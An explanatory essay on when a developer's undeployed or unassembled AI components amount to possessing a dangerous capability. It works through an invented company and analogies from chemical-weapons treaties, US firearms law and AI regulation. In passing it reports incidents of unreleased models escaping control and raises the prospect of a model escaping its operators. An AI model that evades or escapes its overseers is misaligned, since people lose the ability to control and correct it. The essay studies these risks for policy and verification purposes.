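# When undeployed or unassembled AI capabilities count as possession, and how verification could detect them

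## What a dangerous AI capability is made of

A dangerous AI capability is an AI system's ability to cause mass harm or substantially help cause it, for example through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an escape from human control. It depends on a trained model, software that lets the model act, specialist data and tools, computing power, and people who can direct the work. A developer can have all of these without having put them together. Whether that developer possesses the capability matters for AI laws, company safety policies and treaties because the answer affects what the developer must report and guard, and what inspectors should look for.

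Larkfield is an invented company with a strong base model, meaning a model trained on a large body of text and code but not trained further for any particular use, including cyber operations. For ordinary coding, its staff use software every day that lets a model edit files and run programs. The company has also built a set of attack exercises to test its own defences, and it leases 20,000 AI chips. Nobody at Larkfield has ever run the four together. Does Larkfield possess a cyberattack capability?

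### The components

The base model is the most expensive part to make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as feeding a model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining produces weights, the numbers that the model has learned, which are stored as files that anyone with access can copy. In a 2026 essay for OpenAI, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that pretraining creates a model's latent capabilities and that later work only draws them out. He tracks progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text or code it has not seen, but says nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which score. If he is right, Larkfield's model may have latent cyber capabilities even though Larkfield never trained it for cyber operations.

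A base model also has too many ordinary uses to list. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper on testing for dangerous capabilities, observed that the usual ways of building general-purpose systems tend to produce beneficial and harmful capabilities together. For example, a system that writes working software can also help write malware.

Further training adapts the base model to a particular use. Developers may show it examples from one field, such as radiological images, or they may use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, they use a form of reinforcement learning in which answers can be checked for correctness. Every commercial chatbot is built with these same methods. Further training takes less computing power than pretraining but a good deal of human labour, and the gains can be large. OpenAI's published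 scores show little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that the company's progress between the two, from 2023 to late 2025, came almost entirely from further training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. He also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

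The next component is the harness, often called scaffolding, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other software. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares the model to a carpenter, whose overall capabilities depend on her tools, and points out that better tools can improve the whole system while the model stays much the same. Companies use harnesses for software engineering, research and customer service. Larkfield's coding harness lets a model run a program, read the result and try again, and an agent attacking a network would need to do much the same.

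Specialist data and tools supplement general training where it is weak. For cyber operations, these might be records of known software flaws, practice networks or scanning programs. Developers sometimes filter dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, so someone with a specialist collection may have exactly what the base model lacks. Defenders need the same material. In one competition cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such results are useful both for repairing software and for breaking into it, and the report leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. Larkfield's exercises are also ambiguous because, if a program can check whether an attack succeeded, an exercise written as a test could in principle also serve as a reinforcement learning task.

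Developers need computing power to train a model and then to run it. The second use matters more than it once did, because reasoning models do much of their work while running. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that extra computing at that stage can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training budget would suggest. Computing power is the least distinctive component, since a developer can rent it and use it for almost anything.

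Older figures suggest that if Larkfield leases 20,000 H100 chips, it could repeat GPT-4's training run in roughly 40 days. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and it puts the later H100 at about three times as good as the A100. The article also cites an estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Larkfield's fleet is small compared with those of the leading companies, but further training needs much less computing power than pretraining does.

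A dangerous capability also depends on its operators. The think tank CSIS, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, judges a dangerous capability by what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. By that test, files that give a skilled team a dangerous capability may give a beginner much less. The model can also supply skill. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Operators should have less to do as AI agents come to need less human direction. Larkfield evidently has, or has hired, people who understand attacks well enough to write exercises about them, as any company with a serious security team does.

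### From pretraining to release

Developers combine these components in stages, which overlap in practice. They first pretrain a base model. In elicitation, they use prompting, further training or tooling to try to bring out the most that the model can do. In assembly, they connect the model to its harness, data, tools and computing power so that somebody can use the capability. They may also store the weights at any point after pretraining.

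In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, argued that even storing a powerful model's weights could pose an unacceptable risk, because somebody might steal them. It also noted that training is much harder to reverse than release. A company can take a model off its public service to stop outsiders from misusing it there, but the risk of theft lasts for as long as the company holds the weights without strong security.

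Internal deployment usually means that a system is available only to the organisation that built it. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that a developer uses for privileged tasks, meaning tasks that shape its own research, development or infrastructure, even if customers can use the model too. They do so because a model that helps to train its successor continues to do so after it goes on sale. But models available only to their developer matter most for the question of what a developer holds and has not released. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a recent example. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's investigation of the company described three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October 2026, and linked Anthropic's faster progress to them.

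Limited access falls between internal use and public release. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one approach under consideration for advanced systems, in which the companies would offer them through enterprise, scientific and mathematical applications and keep their full capabilities from the public. Public release can mean an online service, which the developer can withdraw, or downloadable weights, which nobody can recall.

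A capability is unassembled if nobody has combined its parts. It is undeployed if the developer does not offer it to outsiders, though it may still be complete and in daily use. Anthropic's three models were undeployed but fully assembled as research assistants, because its staff were working with them. Larkfield's cyber capability, if it has one, is both undeployed and unassembled. A capability can also be unassembled after release. If a developer publishes the weights of a base model, any danger the model holds may stay latent until a user adds the missing parts.

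An undeployed system already works, though its owner keeps it private, so an inspector could in principle test it. With an unassembled capability there is nothing to test yet, and the inspector has to estimate what the parts would do if somebody combined them. Most of the recent alarm is about undeployed systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources. The year's incidents with unreleased models also involved systems that people had already set running, so this reporting provides little evidence about a company in Larkfield's position.

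The word "deploy" is also ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that in most of the cases it examined, the term could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions expressly included internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether even the European Union's AI Act covers internal deployment.

### What turns on the word "possession"

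Saying that a developer possesses a dangerous capability could have at least four consequences. The mildest is a duty to declare it. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe how they have used a model and expect to use it. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither text specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployment. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that a single adviser in California is responsible for reviewing the assessments. Both texts also focus on use, so a company that keeps a model in storage may have little to report under either.

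A duty to secure is more demanding. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers commit to protecting their weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves as their models approach set capability thresholds. This duty depends on testing, because if Larkfield never tests its base model for cyber skills, it may never learn that the model needs stronger protection.

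Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* mentions a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders for a 20-year prison term for anyone caught developing superintelligence. That would punish an activity. A ban on possession would need a definition clear enough to convict on, but each of Larkfield's four holdings has an innocent explanation.

Finally, liability arises after harm has occurred. Suppose a thief copied Larkfield's weights, added his own tools and attacked a hospital network. A court might then ask whether Larkfield had been holding something it should have recognised as dangerous, even though it had never assembled the capability.

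The same definition doesn't have to serve all four purposes. A broad definition is acceptable for a reporting duty, since an unnecessary report means some paperwork and perhaps some loss of commercial secrecy. A false positive does far more harm when it leads to a prison sentence. Larkfield might reasonably count as a possessor for reporting but not for punishment.

### Correct and complete declarations

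If developers have a duty to declare, someone has to check what they declare. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) holds that it must verify that a state's declarations are both correct, meaning that what they list is true, and complete, meaning that they leave nothing out. It wants to be able to give assurance that the state has not diverted material from its declared activities and is not running others in secret (IAEA, 2013).

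The agency learned from failure that it had to check whether states' declarations were complete. For two decades its inspectors concentrated in practice on the material and facilities that states had declared. In 1991 they uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq, which had a safeguards agreement in force. The agency's board afterwards affirmed that inspectors had the right and the obligation to look for what states had not declared.

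Suppose Larkfield declares one base model, one harness, one set of exercises and 20,000 leased chips. To check correctness, an inspector would find out whether the model's training history is as Larkfield describes it and whether the chips are doing what Larkfield says. To check completeness, the inspector would have to rule out another block of chips leased through a subsidiary. Because weights are files and easy to copy, the inspector would also have to rule out a second copy that somebody has trained on the attack exercises.

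Even a correct and complete inventory of Larkfield's parts could leave open whether they amount to a capability. Nuclear accounting has this further difficulty to a lesser degree. What belongs on the form depends on what counts as possession. If the form covered only capabilities that the developer had demonstrated, Larkfield could truthfully return it blank.

### Who has asked the question

Little has been written directly on this question. METR's January 2025 post comes closest, saying that possessing a powerful AI can put the public at risk, as can using one internally. But it discusses a trained model that is already powerful, and does not consider a developer that has never combined its model, software and exercises.

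*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommended that evaluators test models with the best enhancements available, and that protective measures start below the level of capability that would cause concern, to leave room for later improvements. It also warned that rules aimed at large training runs would miss cheap additions made afterwards. At least one company's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes a similar practice of preparing the test version of a model with an eye to the tools and scaffolding that an attacker might add. The reviewers welcomed the policy's attention to unexpected enhancements but wanted more detail on how the company accounts for them. None of these sources claims that whoever holds the model and could obtain the additions already possesses the improved capability.

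There are three possible views of when someone possesses a dangerous AI capability. The first is that holding the parts is enough, the second is that only a demonstrated or released capability counts, and the third is that it depends on how long the holder would need to finish it. Few authors defend any of these views in those words, so they have to be partly reconstructed from laws, company rules and treaty proposals, most of them written for other purposes.

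## The view that holding the parts is possession

On this view, Larkfield already has a cyberattack capability because it controls all the parts and its staff know enough to join them. It could start joining them without buying anything, getting outside approval or outsiders noticing.

The argument for counting parts as possession is that outsiders could see or prevent little of the remaining work. Turning steel into a warship takes a shipyard and several years, and a country's rivals can watch the hull go up. Larkfield's engineers would work at their usual desks, connecting software that the company already runs. If that took days or weeks, a rule that applied only after assembly would take effect at a moment that only Larkfield could observe. The rule would also give Larkfield a reason to gather every part but leave the last connection undone, so that it could truthfully deny having the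 capability until it chose to finish the work.

The possibility of theft strengthens the argument, because a thief who copied the weights, the harness and the exercises would have most of what he needed even if Larkfield had never run them together. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, also look at what happens before anyone uses a system, and argue that the design of AI tools may come to shape world order as much as users' choices do. But they are concerned with what laboratories design and release, and a set of unconnected parts belongs to an earlier stage.

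This view conflicts with ordinary usage, in which being able to make a thing is usually different from having it. Someone who owns flour and an oven does not necessarily have bread. Lawmakers have nevertheless counted holding the parts as possession for some weapons that owners can keep in pieces, and their rules show what a similar rule for AI would need.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, forbids its member states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons. Retaining them is a breach in itself, so whether a state is in breach can depend on what counts as a chemical weapon. The OPCW, the body that implements the treaty, publishes the full definition, which covers three kinds of item "together or separately": toxic chemicals and their precursors (the substances used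 to make them), munitions specifically designed to harm people with those chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use directly with such munitions. A state that holds empty nerve-gas shells but no nerve gas therefore has chemical weapons, as does a state that holds the gas but nothing to fire it from, unless it holds the gas for a permitted purpose.

Binary munitions come closest to Larkfield's situation. They keep two chemicals apart and mix them only on the way to the target, so the poison does not exist until somebody uses the weapon. The treaty treats any "key component" of such a system as a precursor, which prevents a state from arguing that it possesses only two chemicals and no weapon. A key component is the precursor that does most to determine how toxic the final product is and that reacts rapidly with the other chemicals in the system.

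Industry needs toxic chemicals, so the definition has an exemption with two conditions. The holder must intend the chemicals for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities must be consistent with that purpose. A pesticide factory may be able to account for many tonnes of a toxic substance, while a laboratory that tests gas masks would struggle to explain the same amount. The treaty has no matching exemption for shells specifically designed to spread the chemicals.

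The treaty takes a similar approach to production facilities. Its definition covers equipment designed or constructed to make certain chemicals, even if it has never run. An inspector can work out the capacity of an unfinished plant from its design. But the definition has minimum thresholds, and excludes, for instance, a facility that could make less than one tonne of the relevant chemicals.

### Firearms

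American firearms law treats parts differently depending on the weapon. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2010) for the National Firearms Act, a tax and registration law, are broadest for machineguns. They count "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled" as a machinegun if one person possesses or controls the parts, with no exception for an owner who meant to use them for something else. A combination of parts counts as a destructive device, such as a bomb or grenade, only if someone designed or intended it for converting a device into one and assembly would be easy. The definition of a rifle does not mention combinations of parts.

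The gap in the rifle definition led to *United States v. Thompson/Center Arms* (1992), in which the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a company "makes" a regulated weapon by packaging a pistol with a conversion kit. The pistol, called the Contender, had a removable handle and a ten-inch barrel. The kit contained a shoulder stock, a wooden fore-end and a 21-inch barrel. An owner who fitted all of it got a long rifle, which the Act did not regulate, but one who fitted the stock and kept the pistol barrel got a short-barrelled rifle. The Act imposed a $200 tax on making a short-barrelled rifle and required the maker to register it. Either conversion took a few minutes at most. The government compared the package to a bicycle that the buyer assembles at home.

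The company won, but a majority of the Justices did not agree on why. Justice Souter, writing for three of the nine, held that parts count before assembly if they can make nothing except a regulated firearm. He took the same view of an ordinary gun kept with parts whose only use is to convert it into a regulated one. The Contender kit differed because many buyers would want both a pistol and a lawful long rifle. Souter found the statute ambiguous about such a kit and applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. He applied it in a tax dispute because the same Act carried prison sentences of up to ten years, without proof that the offender knew he was breaking the law.

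Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, would have gone further and ignored unassembled parts unless the definition of the particular weapon mentioned them. Justice White, writing for the four dissenters, thought that anyone who produces the components of a short-barrelled rifle and keeps them together has made one, even if the parts could also make something else. He objected that his colleagues had closed one loophole but opened another just as large. Seven Justices therefore agreed that a seller could not escape the law by leaving a single-purpose kit unassembled.

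In 2025 the Court returned to the subject under a different statute, the Gun Control Act, which covers any weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. Sellers of such weapons must be licensed, keep records, check buyers' backgrounds and mark each gun with a serial number. Some companies sold kits for home assembly without doing any of this. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), law-enforcement agencies submitted about 1,600 untraceable guns for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. In a government test of one kit, sold under the name "Buy Build Shoot", someone who had never seen it before built a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and instructions from YouTube.

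The Court voted seven to two to reject the claim that the Act could never apply to a kit. Justice Gorsuch reasoned that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one when its function is obvious, as when somebody calls an unopened IKEA box a table. He based his standard for easy conversion on the statute, which classes starter guns as weapons. A person with no special knowledge can make a starter gun fire bullets in less than an hour, and the kit took no longer to assemble.

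The ruling did not settle when a kit is too incomplete to count. Justice Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until no heap remains, and he left it to later cases. The government accepted that the provision does not cover loose triggers or barrels. A frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, does count when sold separately because the Act names it.

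### Four tests applied to Larkfield

These rules draw on four tests: whether one party controls the parts, whether the parts make a sufficient set, how easily the holder could convert them, and what they are for.

Larkfield meets the control test. It owns the model, the harness and the exercises, and its lease lets it decide what the chips do. The parts need not be in the same building, since the plurality in *Thompson/Center* observed that machinegun parts can count even when they are not near each other. The company's skilled staff are harder to classify, because an employee can resign or refuse. Firearms law treats the owner's skill as something that makes conversion easier or harder, rather than as a part, and that seems the better approach here too.

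It is unknown whether Larkfield's set of parts is sufficient. Officials could test whether the pistol kit is sufficient by building the gun and firing it. Larkfield's parts are sufficient only if its base model would become good enough at attacking networks, and an inventory doesn't reveal that. There is also no agreed threshold for a cyber capability. A pistol either fires or doesn't, but a model might be able to break into a neglected office printer and still fail to break into a bank's systems.

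Whether the remaining work counts as easy depends on who sets the time limit. Connecting the harness to the exercises is ordinary programming for a company like Larkfield. Training the model on them would take specialists and almost certainly more than an hour, so Larkfield does not meet the starter-gun standard. But that standard came from a single clause about one kind of gun. If the harm were the loss of a national power grid, a legislature could reasonably decide that a few weeks of work by the holder's own specialists was easy enough.

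Larkfield has a good defence based on its purpose. It uses its model, harness and chips in ordinary business, and it built the exercises to test its own security. The chemical weapons treaty expressly permits protective purposes, and Justice Souter's test would excuse a set of parts with such an obvious lawful use.

Applied by analogy, the rules give the following results for a company that controls all its parts.

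| Rule | Must the set be complete? | Must assembly be easy? | Does purpose matter? | Does Larkfield possess the capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | No, each item counts alone | No | Yes, for chemicals | No, if type and quantity fit its lawful uses |
| Machinegun parts clause | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the set is sufficient |
| Destructive-device parts clause | Yes | Yes | Yes, design or intent | No |
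| Short-barrelled rifle kit (1992 plurality) | Yes | Left open | Yes, another useful purpose excuses the holder | No |
| Weapon parts kit (2025) | Largely | Yes | Yes, its function as a weapon must be clear | Probably not |

Of the rules here, only the machinegun clause could make Larkfield a possessor, and only that clause disregards both ease of assembly and purpose. Congress wrote it for a weapon that few private citizens have a lawful reason to build. Anyone applying the plain version of the parts view to AI would have to defend using the clause as a model for components with thousands of lawful uses.

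### AI proposals that come close

Some AI proposals would apply well before anyone has a finished dangerous system. The fullest is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits large training runs, restricts research into better training methods and tracks AI chips.

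Scher and colleagues' reason for acting this early resembles the argument for counting parts. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so they want to stop training before it produces such a model, in effect preventing the most important component from being made. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained, which would require more invasive measures.

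They differ from the parts view because their agreement prohibits activities, namely training above a threshold and certain kinds of research, and leaves existing models in use. It also exempts narrow, safe applications such as self-driving cars. Larkfield could keep its base model and harness. It would have to keep its chips in a monitored facility, because the draft suggests a limit of about 16 H100s anywhere else, and Larkfield has 1,250 times that number. But the monitoring would check how the chips are used, and holding the model, the exercises and the chips together would not be a violation.

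Scher and colleagues considered and rejected a stricter approach to parts, in which the coalition would decommission chips and the factories that supply them. They acknowledge that keeping the chips might allow a country that broke the agreement to build superintelligence quickly. Under the stricter approach, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version to preserve the economic value of existing AI and make the agreement politically achievable.

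That choice leaves a gap for a fleet the size of Larkfield's. Suppose each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run achieves 40% of that. The fleet would reach 10²² operations, the suggested threshold for approval and monitoring, in about 20 minutes, and the prohibition at 10²⁴ in about a day and a half, so inspectors would have to notice a violation very quickly. A small amount of further training could also stay below both thresholds, and the proposal identifies new methods that get more out of such training as a major risk. Under a parts rule, Larkfield would have had to report its holdings before training began.

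### The objection that almost everyone has the parts

AI components are general-purpose, so a rule that treated holding them as possession could cover nearly the whole industry. Suppose a legislature copied the machinegun clause and declared that anyone who controls components from which a cyberattack capability can be assembled possesses that capability. The rule would cover every leading developer. It might also cover a university with a rented cluster and an open-weight model, or a hobbyist who had downloaded the same model, a free coding harness and a public list of software flaws.

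The number of possessors would also grow each year without anyone acquiring anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year, and they warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. At that rate, a training run that occupies all of Larkfield's 20,000 chips today would need only about 80 in five years. A parts rule written for a few large companies would therefore gradually come to cover small businesses and then households.

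One response is to raise the threshold for a sufficient set so that only the strongest models count, which would exempt the hobbyist for a time. But the rule would then amount to a list of leading developers, which governments could compile more simply from model size or computing power. It would do little to show which of those companies was close to a working cyber weapon.

Another response is to single out one component, as the Gun Control Act does with the frame or receiver and the chemical weapons treaty does with the key component of a binary munition. For AI, the natural choice is the weights, which cost the most to make and can't be recalled once they are published or stolen. The analogy is imperfect because a receiver is useful only for making a gun, while a base model can draft invoices and translate letters. Still, a rule limited to the weights of the strongest models would be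 much narrower than one covering every combination of model, software and chips. It could also require holders to guard the weights without classifying them as a weapon.

The objection has less force when the consequences are mild. Justice Stevens, dissenting in *Thompson/Center*, thought the rule of lenity should not apply because the company had received fair warning and stood to lose only a $200 tax. By that reasoning a reporting duty could be broad, but it would still fail if it produced too many reports. If everyone with a downloaded model filed a form, the agency would have trouble finding Larkfield's.

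### Showing purpose in software

Industry uses toxic chemicals everywhere, so the chemical weapons treaty had to address the same difficulty, and it does so with the test of purpose. An AI rule could likewise count the parts as possession only when their holder intended them for attack, or when their type and quantity had no believable lawful explanation. This would exempt the university and the hobbyist, and also Larkfield if its account of itself was true.

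Some evidence of purpose does exist for software. If Larkfield's exercises imitated the control systems of water utilities, and the company neither owned nor advised a water utility, the type of exercise would be inconsistent with testing its own defences. If it used thousands of chips for the exercises over several months, the quantity would also be out of proportion to that purpose. Contracts, budgets and internal messages could help show what the company meant to do.

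Training records would probably be the best evidence. They would show whether Larkfield had used an exercise only to test its model or had also trained the model on it with reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. An inspector who found such training would have strong grounds for suspicion, though a developer might train an attacker to test a defence. But by then Larkfield would already have begun assembly. A parts rule is meant to apply before assembly, when the inspector would find records of a general model, a general harness and some security tests.

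Quantity also matters less for files than for chemicals. If a factory holds far more of a toxic substance than its products require, inspectors have reason to question the excess, and if its owners turn to weapons, they may need to buy more of the substance or build new equipment. Larkfield could use its single copy of the model for both customer support and attacks. Its managers could decide overnight to use it for attacks without acquiring anything, and an inspector who had correctly found an innocent purpose one day would see the same inventory the next.

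A written policy against offensive use would also prove little. The shoulder stock in the *Thompson/Center* gun kit carried a carved warning that federal law prohibited using it with a barrel shorter than 16 inches. Justice Scalia took the warning as evidence of the company's intent. Justice Souter replied that nobody could escape liability for what would otherwise be a short-barrelled rifle by carving a warning into it. A company policy carries more weight if the company's software enforces it, for example by blocking certain uses and recording every attempt, but whoever controls that software can usually remove the block.

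Defensive work is another problem for a purpose test. The chemical weapons treaty permits protective research, such as work on gas masks and antidotes, which can often be done with small amounts of poison. But a company that wants to know whether an AI system could break into its network may need a system that is good at breaking in. Larkfield would therefore pass a purpose test even if it assembled the complete capability and used it every night against its own servers, as long as it never attacked anyone else.

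This suggests that the holder's purpose should matter more for some consequences of possession than for others. Any rule that punishes possession should consider purpose, since a company shouldn't be prosecuted for holding useful software for a lawful reason. Purpose is a poor guide to security, because a thief who copied Larkfield's files would have his own purposes, and a model that escaped its operators' control would be dangerous whatever they had wanted it for. A duty to secure the parts could depend on control and a rough judgement of whether the parts are sufficient to produce the capability, regardless of the owner's intentions.

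### When different parties hold the parts

So far Larkfield has controlled everything itself. Suppose instead that it holds only the weights, a cloud company owns the chips, and a security contractor owns the harness and the exercises. None of the three could mount an attack with only what it has.

The machinegun clause would probably not apply, because it requires the parts to be in the possession or under the control of "a person". The rule at issue in *VanDerStok* is of some help with parts sold separately, because the firearms agency considers whether the other necessary parts are available when it judges how easily a kit can become a gun. Availability would matter a great deal for AI. Almost nobody can get strong unpublished weights, but anyone with a credit card and an acceptable account can get chips, so a company with none of its own may be a day away from having them.

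Contracts can also create control without ownership. If Larkfield rents the cloud company's chips and has a licence to run the contractor's exercises, it can assemble the set whenever it likes, and a parts rule should treat it as the holder. The cloud company could still cut it off, but only if it knew what was happening and acted in time. Without those contracts, Larkfield would need the consent of two other businesses, either of which could refuse. If the three had agreed to keep the parts separate to avoid the rule, a court or an inspector would have good reason to treat the three as a single holder.

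A customer who uses a model over the internet may build a powerful harness around it, but the provider keeps the weights and can close the customer's account. The provider could probably write its own harness, but the customer has no practical way to make such a model. This difference is a reason to place the heavier duty on whoever holds the weights, even when someone else owns the more specialised attack tools.

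Governments can avoid some of this by making the state responsible instead of the company. The Chemical Weapons Convention, as published in the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv, requires each member to destroy the chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, or that are located anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A state therefore gains nothing by dividing a weapon among three of its companies. A similar AI treaty could make each government responsible for all the components on its territory.

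National borders would still cause problems, because weights stored in one country can run on chips in another a few minutes after someone sends them. Each government could then truthfully report only part of the set. Even within one country, Larkfield, the cloud company and the contractor could each file a correct and complete list of what they own without any list revealing a capability. An inspector would have to read all three together and see the contracts that let one company use what the others hold.

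## The view that only a demonstrated or released capability counts

On this view, Larkfield has no cyberattack capability today. It will have one only when it offers a working system to outsiders, or when somebody shows that the system can do the damage. Several AI laws and company policies use triggers of this kind, although most combine them with others.

### The case for waiting

A stored file harms nobody until someone copies it or runs it. Someone has to direct a model at a hospital network to damage it, and breaking into computers is already a crime. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed in June, directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This kind of enforcement targets attackers and leaves alone the universities and hobbyists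 that a broad parts rule would treat as possessors.

Waiting also leaves room for research. Developers find out what a model can do by building things with it, and many of those experiments fail or lead to something harmless. Lawmakers have partly accepted this argument. The European Union exempts research done before a product reaches the market, and New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later regulation, without freezing the technology.

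Another argument is that a rule should rest on facts that a regulator can show and a company can check. Gorge News Center reported that in June 2026 Anthropic took two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a directive from Trump that barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable and said he had found no risks that other publicly available models did not also present. Stamos may have been wrong, but outsiders had no published test result they could use to judge his claim or the government's decision. A rule that required a demonstration would at least have given both sides a specific result to debate.

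### Release or demonstration

The view has two versions. Under the release version, a capability counts once the developer makes it available to people outside the company. Release is easy to date, and it can raise the number of people who could misuse the capability from a few hundred employees to millions of customers. Under the demonstration version, a capability counts once a test or an actual attack has shown it, even if the developer has never released the model.

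A model that broke into a replica of a bank's network during a private test would count under the demonstration version only. If nobody has shown what a base model can do but anyone can download it, it would count only under the release version. Supporters of the release version could reasonably apply some duties to every powerful model at release, regardless of what anyone has found in it.

Larkfield does not possess a cyberattack capability under either version. Under the release version, that would still be true even if Larkfield assembled the whole system and ran it every night against its own servers. This is hard to accept if the worry is theft, or harm from the company's own use of the system.

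Under the demonstration version, Larkfield would come to possess the capability on the first night that an exercise succeeded, even if it had needed no further training and its weights were identical to those it held the day before. It seems odd that a company could come to possess something merely by learning about it. But a duty might still sensibly begin with the discovery, just as a duty to remove asbestos might begin when a surveyor finds it, even if it has been in the ceiling for decades. The demonstration version is more convincing as an account of when duties should start than as an account of what Larkfield has.

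### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act (2024) comes closest to a release trigger. It defines "placing on the market" as first making an AI system or a general-purpose model available in the EU. It also regulates "putting into service", which includes a company's first use of a system for its own purposes. The second term applies to systems and not to the models inside them, but a model can easily become a system. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) explains that combining a model with a user interface makes it a system, and that a demonstration on a website can also be one.

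The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, reads the second exemption as covering the period before any deployment, internal or external. If Larkfield's base model were only in storage, it would therefore probably fall outside the Act.

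The position of a general-purpose model in internal use is less certain. Apollo Research points out that the provision on such models mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service, so a developer could argue that internal use does not count. The EU AI Act's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* supports the opposite reading, although a recital explains a law and guides courts but does not bind them by itself. It treats a provider's own model as being on the market once the provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. It makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

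The recital could mean that Larkfield's coding assistant triggers the company's duties under the Act, while its attack exercises, oddly, play no part. Suppose staff use the assistant in Europe. The harness has turned the model into a system, which Larkfield has put into service for its own use. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, which Larkfield's 20,000 chips could perform in about two weeks at the speed assumed earlier. If the model's training exceeded that threshold, the recital would bring the model under the Act.

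Some duties begin before a model is released. According to a legal briefing on Lexis+, the European Commission accepts that certain duties of model providers relate to development. One requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, protect a model's weights throughout its life, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks before placing it on the market.

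### California and New York

California's SB 53, in the version AGORA published as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any further training. Larkfield's chips would need about 145 days to perform that many operations, so the law might or might not apply to the company. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

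The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes dangers that arise before a model's release, because it covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One qualifying incident is a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that Larkfield's staff directed closely would probably fall outside that clause.

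Only some of the duties under SB 53 depend on a model's release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, meaning that it makes the model available to third parties for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. But a large developer must already have published a safety framework, and must follow it. The framework has to describe how the company secures unreleased weights, manages risks from internal use, and reviews its risk assessments before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. The public does not see the assessments of internal use. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed them from the public disclosure requirements, and the summaries sent to the state are confidential.

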